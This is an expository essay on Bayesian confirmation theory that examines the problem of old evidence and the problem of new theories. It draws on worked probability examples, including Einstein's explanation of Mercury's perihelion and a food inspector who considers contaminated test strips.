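# New Theories and Old Evidence: Two Linked Problems for Bayesian Confirmation

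## What the two problems are and how they are connected

Bayesian confirmation theory is an account in the philosophy of science of what it means for evidence to support a hypothesis. Its defenders represent how strongly a person believes a proposition as a number between 0 and 1, called a credence, and hold that a rational person's credences obey the rules of probability. On this account, evidence supports a hypothesis when learning the evidence makes the hypothesis more probable.

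Two objections to Bayesian confirmation theory arise when a scientist thinks of a new theory and defends it with old data. Clark Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, argued that on Bayesian principles a fact everyone already knows cannot support any theory. Philosophers now call this the problem of old evidence. John Earman, in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), pressed the problem of new theories, which is that a theory nobody has thought of has no probability for evidence to raise. Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, observed that philosophers still widely regard Glymour's problem as one of the most pressing challenges to the Bayesian account, and none of the many proposed solutions as definitive.

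### Credence and conditionalization

Aronowitz, in *The Problem of New Theories*, explains the machinery with a fridge. A person thinks it as likely as not that there are pears in the fridge, and thinks that if there are, a roommate has very probably been shopping. Let H be the hypothesis that the roommate went shopping and E the evidence that there are pears. This division of credence fits the story:

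| | Pears (E) | No pears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roommate shopped (H) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Roommate did not shop | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The prior of H, its probability before the person looks, is 0.5. The conditional probability of H given E, written P(H | E), is the share of the pears column in which H is true, which is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. When the person opens the door and sees pears, the "no pears" column drops out and the remaining numbers grow in proportion until they sum to 1 again. The new probability of H, its posterior, is therefore 0.8. Bayesians call this rule conditionalization, and it says that after a person learns E, their new probability for H equals their old P(H | E). In the Bayesian sense, E confirms H when P(H | E) is greater than P(H), as it is here (0.8 compared with 0.5).

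The likelihood runs in the other direction. It is the probability that the hypothesis gives to the evidence, P(E | H). In this example it also comes to 0.8, but only because H and E started out equally probable. In general the two numbers differ, and Bayes' theorem relates them:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

A hypothesis gains, on this formula, to the extent that it makes the evidence more probable than the evidence was beforehand.

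### Why a known fact seems to confirm nothing

If the person shuts the fridge and looks again, the second look changes nothing, and nobody would want it to. Glymour's cases are different because the theory came after the evidence was known. Copernicus argued from millennia of astronomical observations. Newton argued for universal gravitation from Kepler's second and third laws, which were older than the *Principia*. In 1915 Einstein argued for his gravitational field equations from an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had established more than half a century earlier.

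The Bayesian rules appear to forbid all three arguments. The derivation takes three steps.

1. Scientists already know E, so P(E) = 1 and P(not-E) = 0.
2. The part of H's probability that falls outside E cannot be larger than P(not-E), so it is 0. Hence P(H & E) = P(H).
3. By the definition of conditional probability, P(H | E) = P(H & E) / P(E) = P(H) / 1 = P(H).

The posterior equals the prior, so E does not confirm H. Glymour reaches the same result through Bayes' theorem. Once E is certain, its likelihood is 1 on every hypothesis with nonzero probability, so a theory that explains E loses its advantage over one that has nothing to do with E.

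Allowing for slight doubt about a measurement barely helps. Suppose P(E) is 0.999. Since a likelihood cannot exceed 1, the posterior can be at most 1/0.999 times the prior, an increase of about a tenth of one percent. A theory with a prior of 0.2 could rise only to 0.2002. Yet physicists found Einstein's argument from Mercury enormously forceful, as Glymour points out, and so small an increase does not reflect that. The ceiling of 1/P(E) falls gradually as P(E) rises, from a factor of 10 when P(E) is 0.1 to a factor of 2 when it is 0.5. *Degrees of Belief as Basis for Scientific Reasoning* (2012) treats full certainty as one instance of a more general problem, and maintains that anyone troubled by the special case should also be troubled by the general one.

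Some philosophers have responded by changing the measure of support. In 1999, David Christensen and James Joyce proposed comparing P(H | E) with P(H | not-E) instead of with P(H) (cited in Wenmackers and Romeijn 2016, *New Theory about Old Evidence*). The difference between P(H | E) and P(H | not-E) can stay large when E is nearly certain. In the earlier example, if H entails E, this difference is 0.2002, while the rise from prior to posterior is only 0.0002. But when P(E) is exactly 1, computing P(H | not-E) requires dividing by zero. Easwaran (2011), in *Bayesianism II*, notes that the various measures agree on whether there is any confirmation but disagree about how much. A better measure of support also does not by itself give a scientist any reason to believe the theory more than before.

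### A hypothesis outside the original set

Glymour considered another reply, that "an ideal Bayesian would never suffer the embarrassment of a novel theory". Such a reasoner would have assigned a prior to every possible theory at the start and updated these priors as the data came in, so no evidence would ever be old relative to a theory. Glymour answered that the Bayesian account was meant to explain scientific argument by supposing that good scientists are approximately ideal Bayesians. Good scientists do meet novel theories, so an idealization that excludes such theories leaves out part of what the account was supposed to explain.

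In Aronowitz's story, the person notices that the pears still have leaves and have no stickers, and thinks of a new theory: Nina, a friend who grows pears, may have paid a surprise visit. The table above has no row for this theory, and conditionalization can't add one because it only deletes columns and rescales what is left.

Charles Chihara raised this difficulty in 1987, and Earman took it up in 1992. It rests on the assumption that the theoretical framework is fixed, which Gillies (2001) named in the title of *Bayesianism and the Fixity of the Theoretical Framework*. There are two ways to state the result. If the credences cover only a fixed set of hypotheses, a hypothesis outside the set has no probability. If the hypotheses in the set already share the whole probability of 1, a new hypothesis incompatible with them has probability 0. The second version is no better, because no evidence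 can raise a probability of 0. P(H & E) can never be larger than P(H), so if P(H) is 0, P(H | E) is 0 for every possible E.

John Norton's *Challenges to Bayesian Confirmation Theory* gives examples in which this matters. Einstein claimed in 1905 that simultaneity depends on the frame of reference. Critics found this bizarre, and many refused for years to take it seriously. Bohr's 1913 theory of the atom seemed to require both that bound electrons radiate and that they do not, and the natural prior for a contradiction is zero. Yet physicists came to accept both theories on the evidence.

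A common precaution is to include a catch-all hypothesis, the hypothesis that none of the explicitly stated hypotheses is true. It holds some probability in reserve, and a new theory can be given a share of it, which Earman calls "shaving off". Whether this is enough depends partly on how the theory is new. Earman distinguished two kinds of novelty. In the milder kind, the new theory spells out a possibility that was already within the range of theories worth taking seriously. Scientists had overlooked it because they are not logically omniscient, meaning that they do not see every logical truth and every consequence of what they believe. In the more radical kind, the space of possibilities itself changes significantly. Splitting "pears" into "shop pears" and "farm pears" is close to the mild kind, while adding Nina to a list that contained only "the roommate shopped" and "nobody shopped"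 looks more like the radical kind. The line between the two is not sharp, however. Wenmackers and Romeijn point out that the same change can count as radical if the credences covered only the stated hypotheses, and as mild if they included a catch-all from the start.

Not everyone accepts that any of this is a fault in Bayesian theory. Norton describes the natural reply, which is that forming new hypotheses belongs to discovery and a logic doesn't have to supply the ideas it evaluates. That seems right, but it only addresses how people come by new theories. Aronowitz separates this from the question of how people should adjust their credences once a new theory has occurred to them. The reply leaves open what credence someone who has just thought of Nina should give to that possibility.

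Maher (1995), in *Probabilities for new theories*, goes further and concludes that Bayesian theory already copes with theories that nobody had previously entertained. On Maher's view, we can use Bayesian theory to say what sorts of method should assign probabilities to them, and the probabilities of existing theories may change as a result. This need not contradict the fact that conditionalizing cannot raise a probability from 0, but Maher's conclusion must then rest on some other part of Bayesian theory, as the mention of methods suggests. The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as Bayesian theory, but it isn't only verbal. Wenmackers and Romeijn quote William Talbott's observation that introducing a rival can reduce the support for a well-confirmed theory, and that conditionalization does not explain the reduction. Maher grants that such changes occur, but working out how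 large they should be requires a principle beyond conditionalization, whether or not that principle counts as new.

### Where the two problems meet

A theory invented after the data were collected raises both problems. It first needs a probability, and then the old data must be able to change that probability. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore conclude that Glymour's problem cannot be stated for a theory that has no probability.

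Solving the first problem carelessly makes the second one worse. Suppose a new hypothesis H entails E, while its rivals together give E a probability of 0.1. A person who had never heard of E would give H a probability of 0.1, and on learning E would raise it to 10/19, or about 0.53. The inventor of H already knows E and, impressed by how well H accounts for it, may well give H a probability of 0.53 from the start. If the inventor then treats 0.53 as a prior and updates on E as though it were newly learned, the result is 100/109, or about 0.92, and E has been counted twice. Earman raised this worry about double counting, which changes how we should read Glymour's equation, P(H | E) = P(H). The equation is correct when the initial probability already reflects E, but if the inventor set E aside in choosing that probability, it prevents E from ever counting.

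So it matters a good deal where the prior came from, and the theory's inventor may not know. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that the prior has to be chosen after the fact, and suggest basing it on base rates or other objective information. That is sensible where base rates exist, as they might for faulty equipment, but it is hard to see what the base rate would be for theories of gravitation.

In *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, Eells sorts the cases by whether the theory came before or after the evidence, whether we ask about confirmation when the theory appears or later, and whether the theory's author designed it to explain the evidence. The cases relate to the two problems as follows.

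| Case | Which problem arises | Eells's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Theory first, evidence second, and one asks later | Old evidence only | E raised the theory's probability once and remains evidence for it |
| Evidence first, and the author designed the theory to explain it | Both | E itself gives no support |
| Evidence first, no such design, and one asks as the theory appears | Both | Something other than E must do the confirming |
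| Evidence first, no such design, and one asks later | Both, carried over from when the theory appeared | Solved if the previous case is |

The table leaves out new theories that will be tested only against future data, because they involve no old evidence. Such a theory only needs to be assigned a first probability.

When the theory T came first, Eells distinguishes between E confirming T and E being evidence for T. Confirming is an event that happens once, when someone learns E and the probability of T goes up. E is evidence for T afterwards because that event took place. This is plausible, but it makes whether E counts for or against T depend on the order of learning. In Eells's example, T starts at 0.5 and would have probability 0.7 given E, 0.9 given F and 0.8 given both. Learning E raises T from 0.5 to 0.7 for a person who learns E first, but lowers it from 0.9 to 0.8 for a person who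 already knows F. Eells also gives a repair that Brian Skyrms suggested, which is to compare the probability of T on the total evidence with its probability on everything except E. In either order, these are 0.8 and 0.9, so E counts against T.

Eells's verdict on designed theories is harder to accept. He holds that if knowledge of E guided the author in framing T so as to explain E, then E does not confirm T, and the Bayesian equation P(T | E) = P(T) gives the right answer. But the equation gives the same answer for theories that nobody designed around E, where Eells thinks it needs explaining away, so its agreement with intuition about designed theories is weak evidence in its favor. Some cases do support Eells. Norton mentions the hypothesis that the world was created in 4004 BC with a misleading fossil record, which gains no support from the fossils. Yet Eells allows a designed theory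 to draw support from the very fact that its truth would explain E, which is hardly different from being supported by E. Another possibility is that the designer's first probability for the theory already includes whatever support E provides. In that case E does support the theory, and the mistake would be to count that support twice.

The remaining case is a theory whose author did not have E in mind. Eells reasons that since E was certain throughout, any confirmation must come from some other proposition that became certain when the theory appeared. The leading candidate is the proposition that the theory stands in the right logical relation to E.

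## Mercury's orbit: two ways to let a known fact support a new theory

Mercury's orbit is an ellipse whose closest point to the Sun, the perihelion, shifts slightly forward with each revolution. The pull of the other planets accounts for most of this motion. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported a small remainder that Newton's theory did not explain. By 1915 astronomers put the remainder at 45 arcseconds per century, give or take 5 (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). On 18 November of that year Einstein presented a derivation of 43 arcseconds from general relativity, his new theory of gravitation.

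A theory built to fit a fact seems to earn less credit for fitting it, so it matters whether Einstein built general relativity around the anomaly. Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, says he did not, and that he had heart palpitations when he discovered that the anomaly followed from the theory. But Weinstein (2022), in *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence*, cites a letter of December 1907 in which Einstein already hoped that his theory of gravitation would explain the anomaly. Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, describe a manuscript in which Einstein and his friend Michele Besso tried to derive it from an earlier theory, the *Entwurf* ("outline") theory of 1913. They first got 1,821 arcseconds, because Einstein had entered a mass for the Sun that was wrong by a factor of 10 and the result depends on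 the square of the mass. The corrected figure was 18, less than half of what they needed. Einstein kept quiet about the result and held on to the theory for two more years.

Einstein wanted his theory to pass the test of the anomaly, but that did not ensure that it would, as the failure of 1913 shows. Rosenkrantz points out in *Why Glymour Is a Bayesian* that Einstein was looking for a reasonably simple theory that satisfied the general principle of relativity, and that nothing guaranteed that such a theory would also give the right orbit. General relativity therefore fits awkwardly into Eells's division between theories designed to explain the evidence and theories that were not. It seems closer to the second group, since it had no adjustable quantity that Einstein could set to produce the 43 arcseconds per century.

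### Learning what the theory entails

Einstein already knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit before November 1915. In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Garber argued that Einstein learned a logical fact that month, namely that general relativity entails the anomaly. Garber blames the problem of old evidence on the assumption of logical omniscience, under which a theory's initial probability already reflects every known fact it explains. Real scientists have to calculate what a theory entails, and the result can surprise them.

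Garber attributes one way of representing this kind of learning to the statistician I. J. Good. When a scientist discovers that H entails E, she raises P(E | H) to 1 and adjusts her other credences to fit. This doesn't help in the Mercury case, because P(E | H) is already 1. Garber instead proposes that the scientist conditionalize on the statement "H entails E", written H ⊢ E, as she would on any other discovery. This has an effect only if the statement starts with a probability below 1, but the probability axioms normally give every logical truth a probability of 1.

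Garber avoids the difficulty by limiting what the model represents. He compares it to a hand-held calculator, into which the scientist enters only the sentences that matter for the problem at hand. H, E and H ⊢ E all go in as atomic sentences, meaning that the calculator ignores their internal structure. The axioms then constrain only how these sentences combine, and H ⊢ E can have any probability from 0 to 1. To make the symbol behave somewhat like entailment, Garber adds one rule:

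P(H & E & H ⊢ E) = P(H & H ⊢ E)

This is a probabilistic version of modus ponens, the inference from "H" and "H entails E" to "E". Garber then proves that, except in some degenerate cases, infinitely many credence assignments obey the rule, make E certain, and still make P(H | H ⊢ E) greater than P(H), for any values of P(H) and P(H ⊢ E) strictly between 0 and 1.

Suppose H has a prior of 0.1 and E is certain. Before doing the calculation, the scientist thinks there is a 0.6 probability that H will turn out to entail E if H is true, and a 0.2 probability if H is false.

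| | H entails E | H does not entail E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H is true | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| H is false | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Total | 0.24 | 0.76 | 1 |

If the calculation succeeds, the probability of H rises to 0.06 / 0.24 = 0.25. If it fails, the probability falls to 0.04 / 0.76, or about 0.05. The probability of E is 1 throughout.

The increase depends entirely on 0.6 being larger than 0.2. Garber acknowledges this and adds that he found no illuminating way to say when a scientist's credences ought to have this feature. His theorem shows only that they can. The same construction yields credences on which discovering the entailment leaves the probability of H unchanged or lowers it.

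Richard Jeffrey tried to supply the missing reason, also in 1983. In Eells's reconstruction of his argument, E is certain, so a theory that entails not-E is certainly false. Now suppose the scientist learns that H entails one of E and not-E, but not which one. The probability of H is then a weighted average of P(H | H ⊢ E) and zero. Jeffrey assumes that learning this would not lower the probability of H, so the average is at least P(H). Because the average includes a zero, P(H | H ⊢ E) must be greater than P(H), which is what Garber needed. In the example above, Jeffrey's assumption holds as long as the probability that H entails a wrong orbit is no more than 0.36.

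Eells doubts that the assumption is generally reasonable, because a theory that makes more predictions has more chances to be wrong. Suppose H has a prior of 0.6 and the scientist thinks H is as likely to entail E as to entail not-E. Learning that H entails one or the other then lowers its probability to at most 0.5. The assumption fails, yet finding that H entails E might still strongly confirm H. Eells imagines someone who expects Einstein's equations to give a precise orbit, but probably the wrong one. A match would impress this person a great deal, so Jeffrey's condition is sufficient for confirmation but not necessary.

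According to Howson, a refinement that Earman published in 1992 secured the result Garber had only partly achieved. In 2015 Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson replaced entailment with explanation. They consider whether H adequately explains E and whether its nearest competitor does, which gives four possible situations. Their four conditions compare each situation where H explains E with each where it doesn't. H must be more probable when it explains E in three of these comparisons, and at least as probable in the fourth. Under these conditions, learning that H explains E raises the probability of H, and P(E) doesn't have to be 1. This is an improvement because physicists care about explanation and the conditions are easier to judge than Jeffrey's. But the conditions are still assumptions about the scientist's credences, and someone could reject them without violating the probability axioms.

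### Objections to logical learning

Eells accepts Garber's general strategy but thinks he draws an arbitrary line between the logical truths the calculator must know and those it may not know. The calculator must be certain of every tautology in its own language, however long and complicated, but may be uncertain of a statement as simple as "for all x, if x is F then x is F", because that enters as an atomic sentence. Garber can even require certainty about a conditional in the calculator's language but not about one with exactly the same logical form hidden within an atomic sentence. Howson goes further and charges Garber with incoherence. He argues that the credences are coherent only if we ignore what the sentences mean, which he calls "selective blindness". He objects to Hartmann and Fitelson on similar grounds. If the standards for a good explanation are part of the background knowledge,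 then whether H explains E follows from that knowledge, and a coherent reasoner must already be certain of it.

This is a good objection to Garber's formalism as an account of ideal rationality, but it is weaker against the idea that scientists learn logical facts. Einstein's first result for the *Entwurf* theory was a hundred times too large, so he did not see at once what his theories entailed. Eells suggests that the boundary should depend on how complex a logical fact is, but he does not offer a measure of complexity.

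Another worry is that Garber has not shown that the new sentence means "H entails E". Van Fraassen (1988), in *The problem of old evidence*, imagines a stubborn Bayesian who insists that the scientist must have conditionalized on something and gives that unknown proposition a name. Garber needs more than a name, and requiring the new sentence to obey modus ponens is not enough, because "H and E" obeys it too. Van Fraassen therefore adds a counterpart of conditional proof, the principle that if E follows whenever one supposes H, then H entails E. In probabilistic terms, if H never occurs without E in any state of opinion that the scientist could reach by further learning, then H ⊢ E has probability 1. But E is already certain, so it is certain in all of those states. H ⊢ E is therefore already certain too, and the scientist cannot later discover it.

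Garber could reply that the added principle is too strong. Someone who is certain about Mercury's orbit has no reason to think that every theory, including theories in biology, entails it. Van Fraassen argues that a better principle would have to refer to states of opinion in which E is not certain. Logical learning would then depend on the counterfactual credences it seemed to make unnecessary.

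Howson's main objection is that Garber misidentifies what confirms general relativity. Physicists from Einstein onward have said that Mercury's orbit confirms it. On Garber's account the orbit confirms nothing, and the confirmation comes from the mathematical fact that the theory entails the orbit. Howson finds it bizarre that arithmetic could confirm a theory of gravitation. He accepts that discovering the entailment probably made physicists more confident, but a drug could do that too without being evidence for the theory.

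The objection is fair, but the orbit matters more in Garber's account than Howson allows. Finding that a theory entails an advance of 43 arcseconds counts in its favor only because the advance really is about 43. If astronomers had measured 18, the same discovery would have refuted general relativity. Garber uses logical learning only to explain how Einstein's confidence rose in 1915. To explain why the orbit is still good evidence for people who learned both the theory and the fact long ago, he relies on some version of the counterfactual approach.

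### Credences for someone who does not know the fact

The counterfactual approach uses the probability the evidence would have for someone who did not already know it. Howson and Peter Urbach defended a version of this approach in their textbook on Bayesian reasoning. They remove E from the scientist's background knowledge as far as possible and then calculate its probability from the competing theories.

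Suppose again that H has a prior of 0.1. A person who did not know E would give it a probability of 0.9 if H were true and 0.05 if H were false. Then:

P(E) = (0.1 × 0.9) + (0.9 × 0.05) = 0.135

P(H | E) = 0.09 / 0.135 = 0.67, approximately

The orbit itself now raises the probability of H from 0.1 to about 0.67. The prior odds on H are 1 to 9, and the likelihood ratio, P(E | H) / P(E | not-H), is 0.9 / 0.05 = 18. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 18 to 9, or 2 to 1.

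Rosenkrantz defends this kind of calculation without imagining a person ignorant of E. He treats a likelihood as a timeless relation between propositions, like logical implication, so Newton's theory makes the anomaly just as improbable after Le Verrier reported it as before. Howson now takes the same view. Jan Sprenger has also proposed reading likelihoods counterfactually, as the probability E would have if H were true, regardless of what the speaker knows about E.

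Howson sets the probability of Mercury's anomaly given general relativity at 1, because the theory's prediction of 43 arcseconds per century lies well within the observers' margin of error. Newton's theory predicts an anomaly of zero, and the observed 45 differs from zero by nine times the stated error, so Howson gives it an extremely small probability on that theory. The likelihood ratio is so large that any non-negligible prior for general relativity leads to a high posterior. He thinks physicists' high opinion of the theory's simplicity and unity justifies such a prior, though he gives no number.

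The prior can't be left out altogether. Howson illustrates this with a hypothesis that combines the exact results of 100 coin tosses with the claim that most of the moon is made of green cheese. This hypothesis gives the results a probability of 1, far higher than the fair-coin hypothesis does, but nobody would believe it.

Howson's calculation also treats Newton's theory as the only serious rival. Rosenkrantz quotes Glymour's observation that other theories could accommodate the anomaly too, including Poincaré's extension of Lorentz's theory. Each had a parameter that could be adjusted to fit the anomaly, but could equally have been adjusted to fit infinitely many other values. Rosenkrantz therefore averages the likelihood over all the values the parameter might have taken. A theory that could fit any whole number of arcseconds from 1 to 100 equally well gives 43 a probability of only 0.01,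 so fitting the observed value does little to confirm it. This convincingly explains why physicists preferred a theory with nothing to adjust, but it makes the size of the likelihood ratio depend on which rivals one includes and how one averages over them.

### Objections to counterfactual credences

There is more than one way to remove a fact from a body of beliefs. If a physicist forgets the advance of the perihelion but remembers the observations of Mercury from which astronomers calculated it, the physicist can calculate it again. If the physicist forgets the observations too, it is unclear what else must be forgotten. Van Fraassen asks how nineteenth-century astronomers could have failed to notice the anomaly, and suggests that science, or perhaps politics and the economy, would have had to develop differently. We have little idea what scientists in such a world would have thought of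 Einstein.

Howson now accepts that E may be too entangled with other beliefs to be removed cleanly. He also says the approach is inconsistent if probabilities are a person's actual credences, because P(E) is then 1. He makes the same criticism of Wenmackers and Romeijn, who choose priors after the fact. His own solution uses objective Bayesianism, in which a probability expresses how strongly specified information supports a proposition and need not match anyone's current credences. This removes the inconsistency but only part of the entanglement, because someone still has to specify the information, and the result depends on whether it includes the observations of Mercury.

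Eells raises a further difficulty: without E, the theory might never have existed. This may be true of general relativity. In September 1915 Einstein realized that the *Entwurf* theory could not deal with rotation, and he wrote to the astronomer Erwin Freundlich that he was sure its result for Mercury suffered from the same fault. Weinstein thinks the connection between the two problems led him to give up the theory. If Einstein had never heard of the anomaly, he might have kept the *Entwurf* theory longer, and there may be no answer to the question of what credence he would have had in general relativity. Timeless likelihoods avoid this problem, because what a theory implies about Mercury does not depend on whether anyone has thought of it, but a prior is harder to separate from the people who hold it.

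### Whether there was ever a problem

Some Bayesians think all this effort is unnecessary. Jefferys (2007), in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data*, calls Glymour's argument an elementary error. Let B be everything relevant that a scientist knows apart from E. Glymour's P(E) = 1 is really P(E | E, B) = 1, which is trivially true. Bayes' theorem should instead use P(E | B), which is usually less than 1. On this view, Glymour proved only that nobody may use the same evidence twice.

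Mortera and Thompson (2025), in *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations*, repeat the claim that "there was never an actual problem". In their example, we may know that John won a lottery and still say that his win was very improbable if the lottery was fair. They apply the same reasoning to Mercury and cite a 1992 estimate by Jefferys and James Berger that the orbit favors Einstein's theory over Newton's by about 30 to 1. With a prior of 0.1, general relativity would have a posterior of about 0.77.

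They accept that a theory's history can matter. In a murder case they model, the defendant says the killer was Samoan, and a DNA report supports this. The probability that he is guilty is 36% if he spoke before knowing about the report, but over 90% if he already knew, because a guilty man would then have had a reason to invent the story. The order matters here because it changes how probable the defendant's statement is under each hypothesis. Einstein also knew about Mercury's orbit in advance, but he was much less free to invent a theory that would produce it.

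The calculations are correct, and scientists who use Bayesian statistics routinely do them. But using them to answer Glymour means giving up the assumption his argument relied on, that the probabilities are the scientist's current credences. Rosenkrantz reports that Glymour readily agreed, at a conference, that old evidence is no difficulty for objective Bayesians. So the problem is real for one widely held interpretation of probability, and the people who say it never existed are using another.

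They also need a prior that does not already reflect E. Jefferys says that this prior must be assigned without taking E into account and concedes that doing so might pose problems, but does not address them. Garber assumes in a footnote that a new hypothesis can be added to the model at any time, and that its starting probability may depend on its known relations to past evidence. Both worked examples above also began by giving H a prior of 0.1. Before Einstein formulated general relativity, nobody had any credence in it. Neither logical learning nor counterfactual credences provide a rule for what the first credence in a new theory should be, or for which older hypotheses should give up probability to make room for it.

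## The food inspector: adding a hypothesis after the evidence is in

Wenmackers and Romeijn offer a procedure for giving a new theory its first probability and a rule for adjusting the probabilities of the older theories. They call the framework open-minded Bayesianism and illustrate it with the example of a food safety inspector. She visits a restaurant to find out whether its kitchen takes the required precautions against food poisoning. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of carrying salmonella if the kitchen is clean and a 20% chance if it is careless. She orders five dishes, tests each with a strip, and gets five positive results. Then she wonders whether the strips are contaminated, in which case every test would be positive whatever was in the food.

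| Hypothesis | Chance of a positive test, per dish | Likelihood of five positives |
|---|---|---|
| Clean kitchen | 0.01 | 10^-10 |
| Careless kitchen | 0.2 | 3.2 × 10^-4 |
| Contaminated strips | 1 | 1 |

Until she thinks of the strips, conditionalization works as usual. If she starts with a credence of 0.5 in each kind of kitchen, her posterior for the careless kitchen is 0.9999997, about 3.2 million times her posterior for the clean one. Yet five positives out of five are surprising even for a careless kitchen, which would produce them about once in 3,000 such orders.

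Wenmackers and Romeijn think that people typically introduce a new hypothesis when the evidence is very improbable on all the hypotheses they have considered. But the framework does not cover the decision to look for one, and a low likelihood can't be the only criterion. If the inspector had tested fifty dishes and found ten infected, the number she would expect from a careless kitchen, the probability of that exact sequence of results would still be only about 10^-11. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest that statistical methods for comparing models could help with this decision, but they leave that to further research.

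The inspector also has to redescribe her evidence, from five infected dishes to five positive tests. Contaminated strips would make the positive tests certain, but they would not explain infected dishes. Wenmackers and Romeijn acknowledge this change and conclude that raw data should be sacrosanct, while the interpretation of the data may change with the hypotheses.

### From Shimony's catch-all to Earman's reservoir

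The framework builds on Abner Shimony's 1970 proposal that scientists should assess only the hypotheses someone has seriously put forward, and add others as they come up. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, note that Shimony traced this idea to Hilary Putnam. Shimony put everything not yet proposed into a catch-all hypothesis and advised against giving it a numerical probability.

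Salmon explains in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes* why the likelihood of the catch-all is just as hard to determine. The catch-all includes theories that scientists have not yet discovered, some of which may entail the evidence, so we would have to guess the future history of science to say how probable the evidence is on the catch-all. Salmon proposes comparing two stated theories instead. Their posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, as in the Mercury calculation, and neither factor involves the catch-all. For contaminated strips against a careless kitchen, the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.00032 = 3,125. The inspector should therefore favor the strips unless she initially thought the careless kitchen more than 3,125 times as probable. But the comparison requires a prior for both theories, and she had none for a hypothesis that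 had not occurred to her.

Earman's shaving off supplies one from the catch-all's reservoir of probability, so the theories already on the list keep theirs.

### The vocal version

Wenmackers and Romeijn turn this idea into a formal procedure. In the version they call vocal, the catch-all has a prior, but the inspector writes it as a symbol, τ, and doesn't give it a value. The clean and careless kitchens share the rest equally, so each has a prior of (1 − τ)/2. The likelihood of the evidence on the catch-all is also a symbol, x. The total probability of five positives is then:

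P(E) = (1 − τ) × 0.00016 + τ × x

The inspector can't calculate this, so she can't calculate the absolute posterior of any hypothesis. If τ and x were both 0.1, the careless kitchen would have a posterior of only 0.014. With the same τ and an x of one in a million, it would have a posterior of 0.999. In both cases it is 3.2 million times as probable as the clean kitchen, because the unknown terms cancel when she divides one posterior by the other.

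When she thinks of the strips, she divides τ into a prior for the new hypothesis and a smaller remainder for the new catch-all. She does this retroactively, choosing the prior that the hypothesis should have had before she ran any tests. Then she applies Bayes' theorem to the five positives. Suppose that she treats the three stated hypotheses as equally probable beforehand, so that each has a prior of 1/3 within the theoretical context (the set of hypotheses explicitly under consideration). Then:

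P(strips | E) / P(careless | E) = (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 0.00032) = 3,125

Contaminated strips now have a posterior of 0.9997 within the context, and the careless kitchen has 0.0003. Equal priors are generous to the strips, however. If their prior within the context is 0.001, each kitchen hypothesis has 0.4995, and the posterior of the strips is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.4995 × 0.00032), or about 0.86. The clean kitchen's contribution is too small to matter. Other priors give these results:

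| Prior of contaminated strips | Posterior of contaminated strips | Posterior of careless kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 0.0001 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 0.00001 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

The old evidence confirms the new hypothesis in every row. Even in the last row, the probability of contaminated strips rises almost 6,000-fold. But whether the inspector should believe that the strips are contaminated depends on the prior, which the procedure doesn't determine. She might get it from the manufacturer's records. Without such records, retroactive priors face the same difficulties as counterfactual credences, and Wenmackers and Romeijn recognize that the two are similar.

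The absolute probability of the careless kitchen does not change when the inspector thinks of the strips, because the new hypothesis takes its probability entirely from the catch-all. The careless kitchen's probability within the context, however, falls from 0.9999997 to 0.0003. This is how Wenmackers and Romeijn explain Talbott's observation that a new rival can erode the support for an established theory. They compare the inspector's discovery with Garber's logical learning, except that she learns how to express a posterior she previously could not. De Canson defends a related view in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, that becoming aware of a possibility means drawing a finer distinction among the possibilities one already had. De Canson concludes that orthodox Bayesianism can accommodate new possibilities without amendment, and that the usual case against catch-alls fails.

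### The silent and hybrid versions

The silent version leaves out τ and x. The inspector makes every probability conditional on the current context, as if to say, "supposing that one of these hypotheses is true". When a new hypothesis comes up, she enlarges the context, chooses a posterior p for the newcomer directly, and scales down the older hypotheses to make room:

new P(H) = (1 − p) × old P(H)

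She multiplies the probability of every older hypothesis by the same factor, so the ratios among them stay the same. If she gives the contaminated-strips hypothesis a probability of 0.9, the probability that the kitchen is careless drops to about 0.1, but it is still 3.2 million times the probability that the kitchen is clean. The vocal version also preserves these ratios. Wenmackers and Romeijn present this as a counterpart of conditionalization, which removes possibilities and preserves the ratios among those that remain.

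The silent version is simpler, but it doesn't require the inspector to consult the five positive tests when she chooses a posterior for the strips. She may choose 0.9 or 0.1. Sterkenburg and de Heide point out that for any such posterior, one can calculate a prior that would have led to it. A posterior of 0.5, for instance, corresponds to a prior of about 0.00016. So the silent version and a retroactive variant of it allow exactly the same final credences, but differ in how the inspector justifies them. If she picks the posterior first and works backwards to a prior, the calculation gives her no reason to believe the posterior.

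Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore prefer a hybrid. The inspector reasons silently as long as her list of hypotheses stays the same. When she adds one, she switches to the vocal version, gives the new hypothesis a retroactive prior, and recalculates all the posteriors. She then returns to silent reasoning with the longer list. Wenmackers and Romeijn liken the silent periods to what the historian Thomas Kuhn called normal science, and the vocal ones to scientific revolutions.

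### Earman's objections to shaving off

Earman himself was not satisfied with shaving off, partly because it gives later theories smaller and smaller priors. Suppose that the catch-all starts with 0.5 and each new theory takes half of what is left. The first theory gets 0.25, the second 0.125, and the tenth only about 0.0005. Strong evidence can make up for a low prior. If the hypothesis of contaminated strips had a prior of 0.0005 within the inspector's context, its probability would still rise to about 0.76. But the tenth theory starts with 1/512 of the first one's probability only because someone thought of it later, and that is not a good reason to believe it less.

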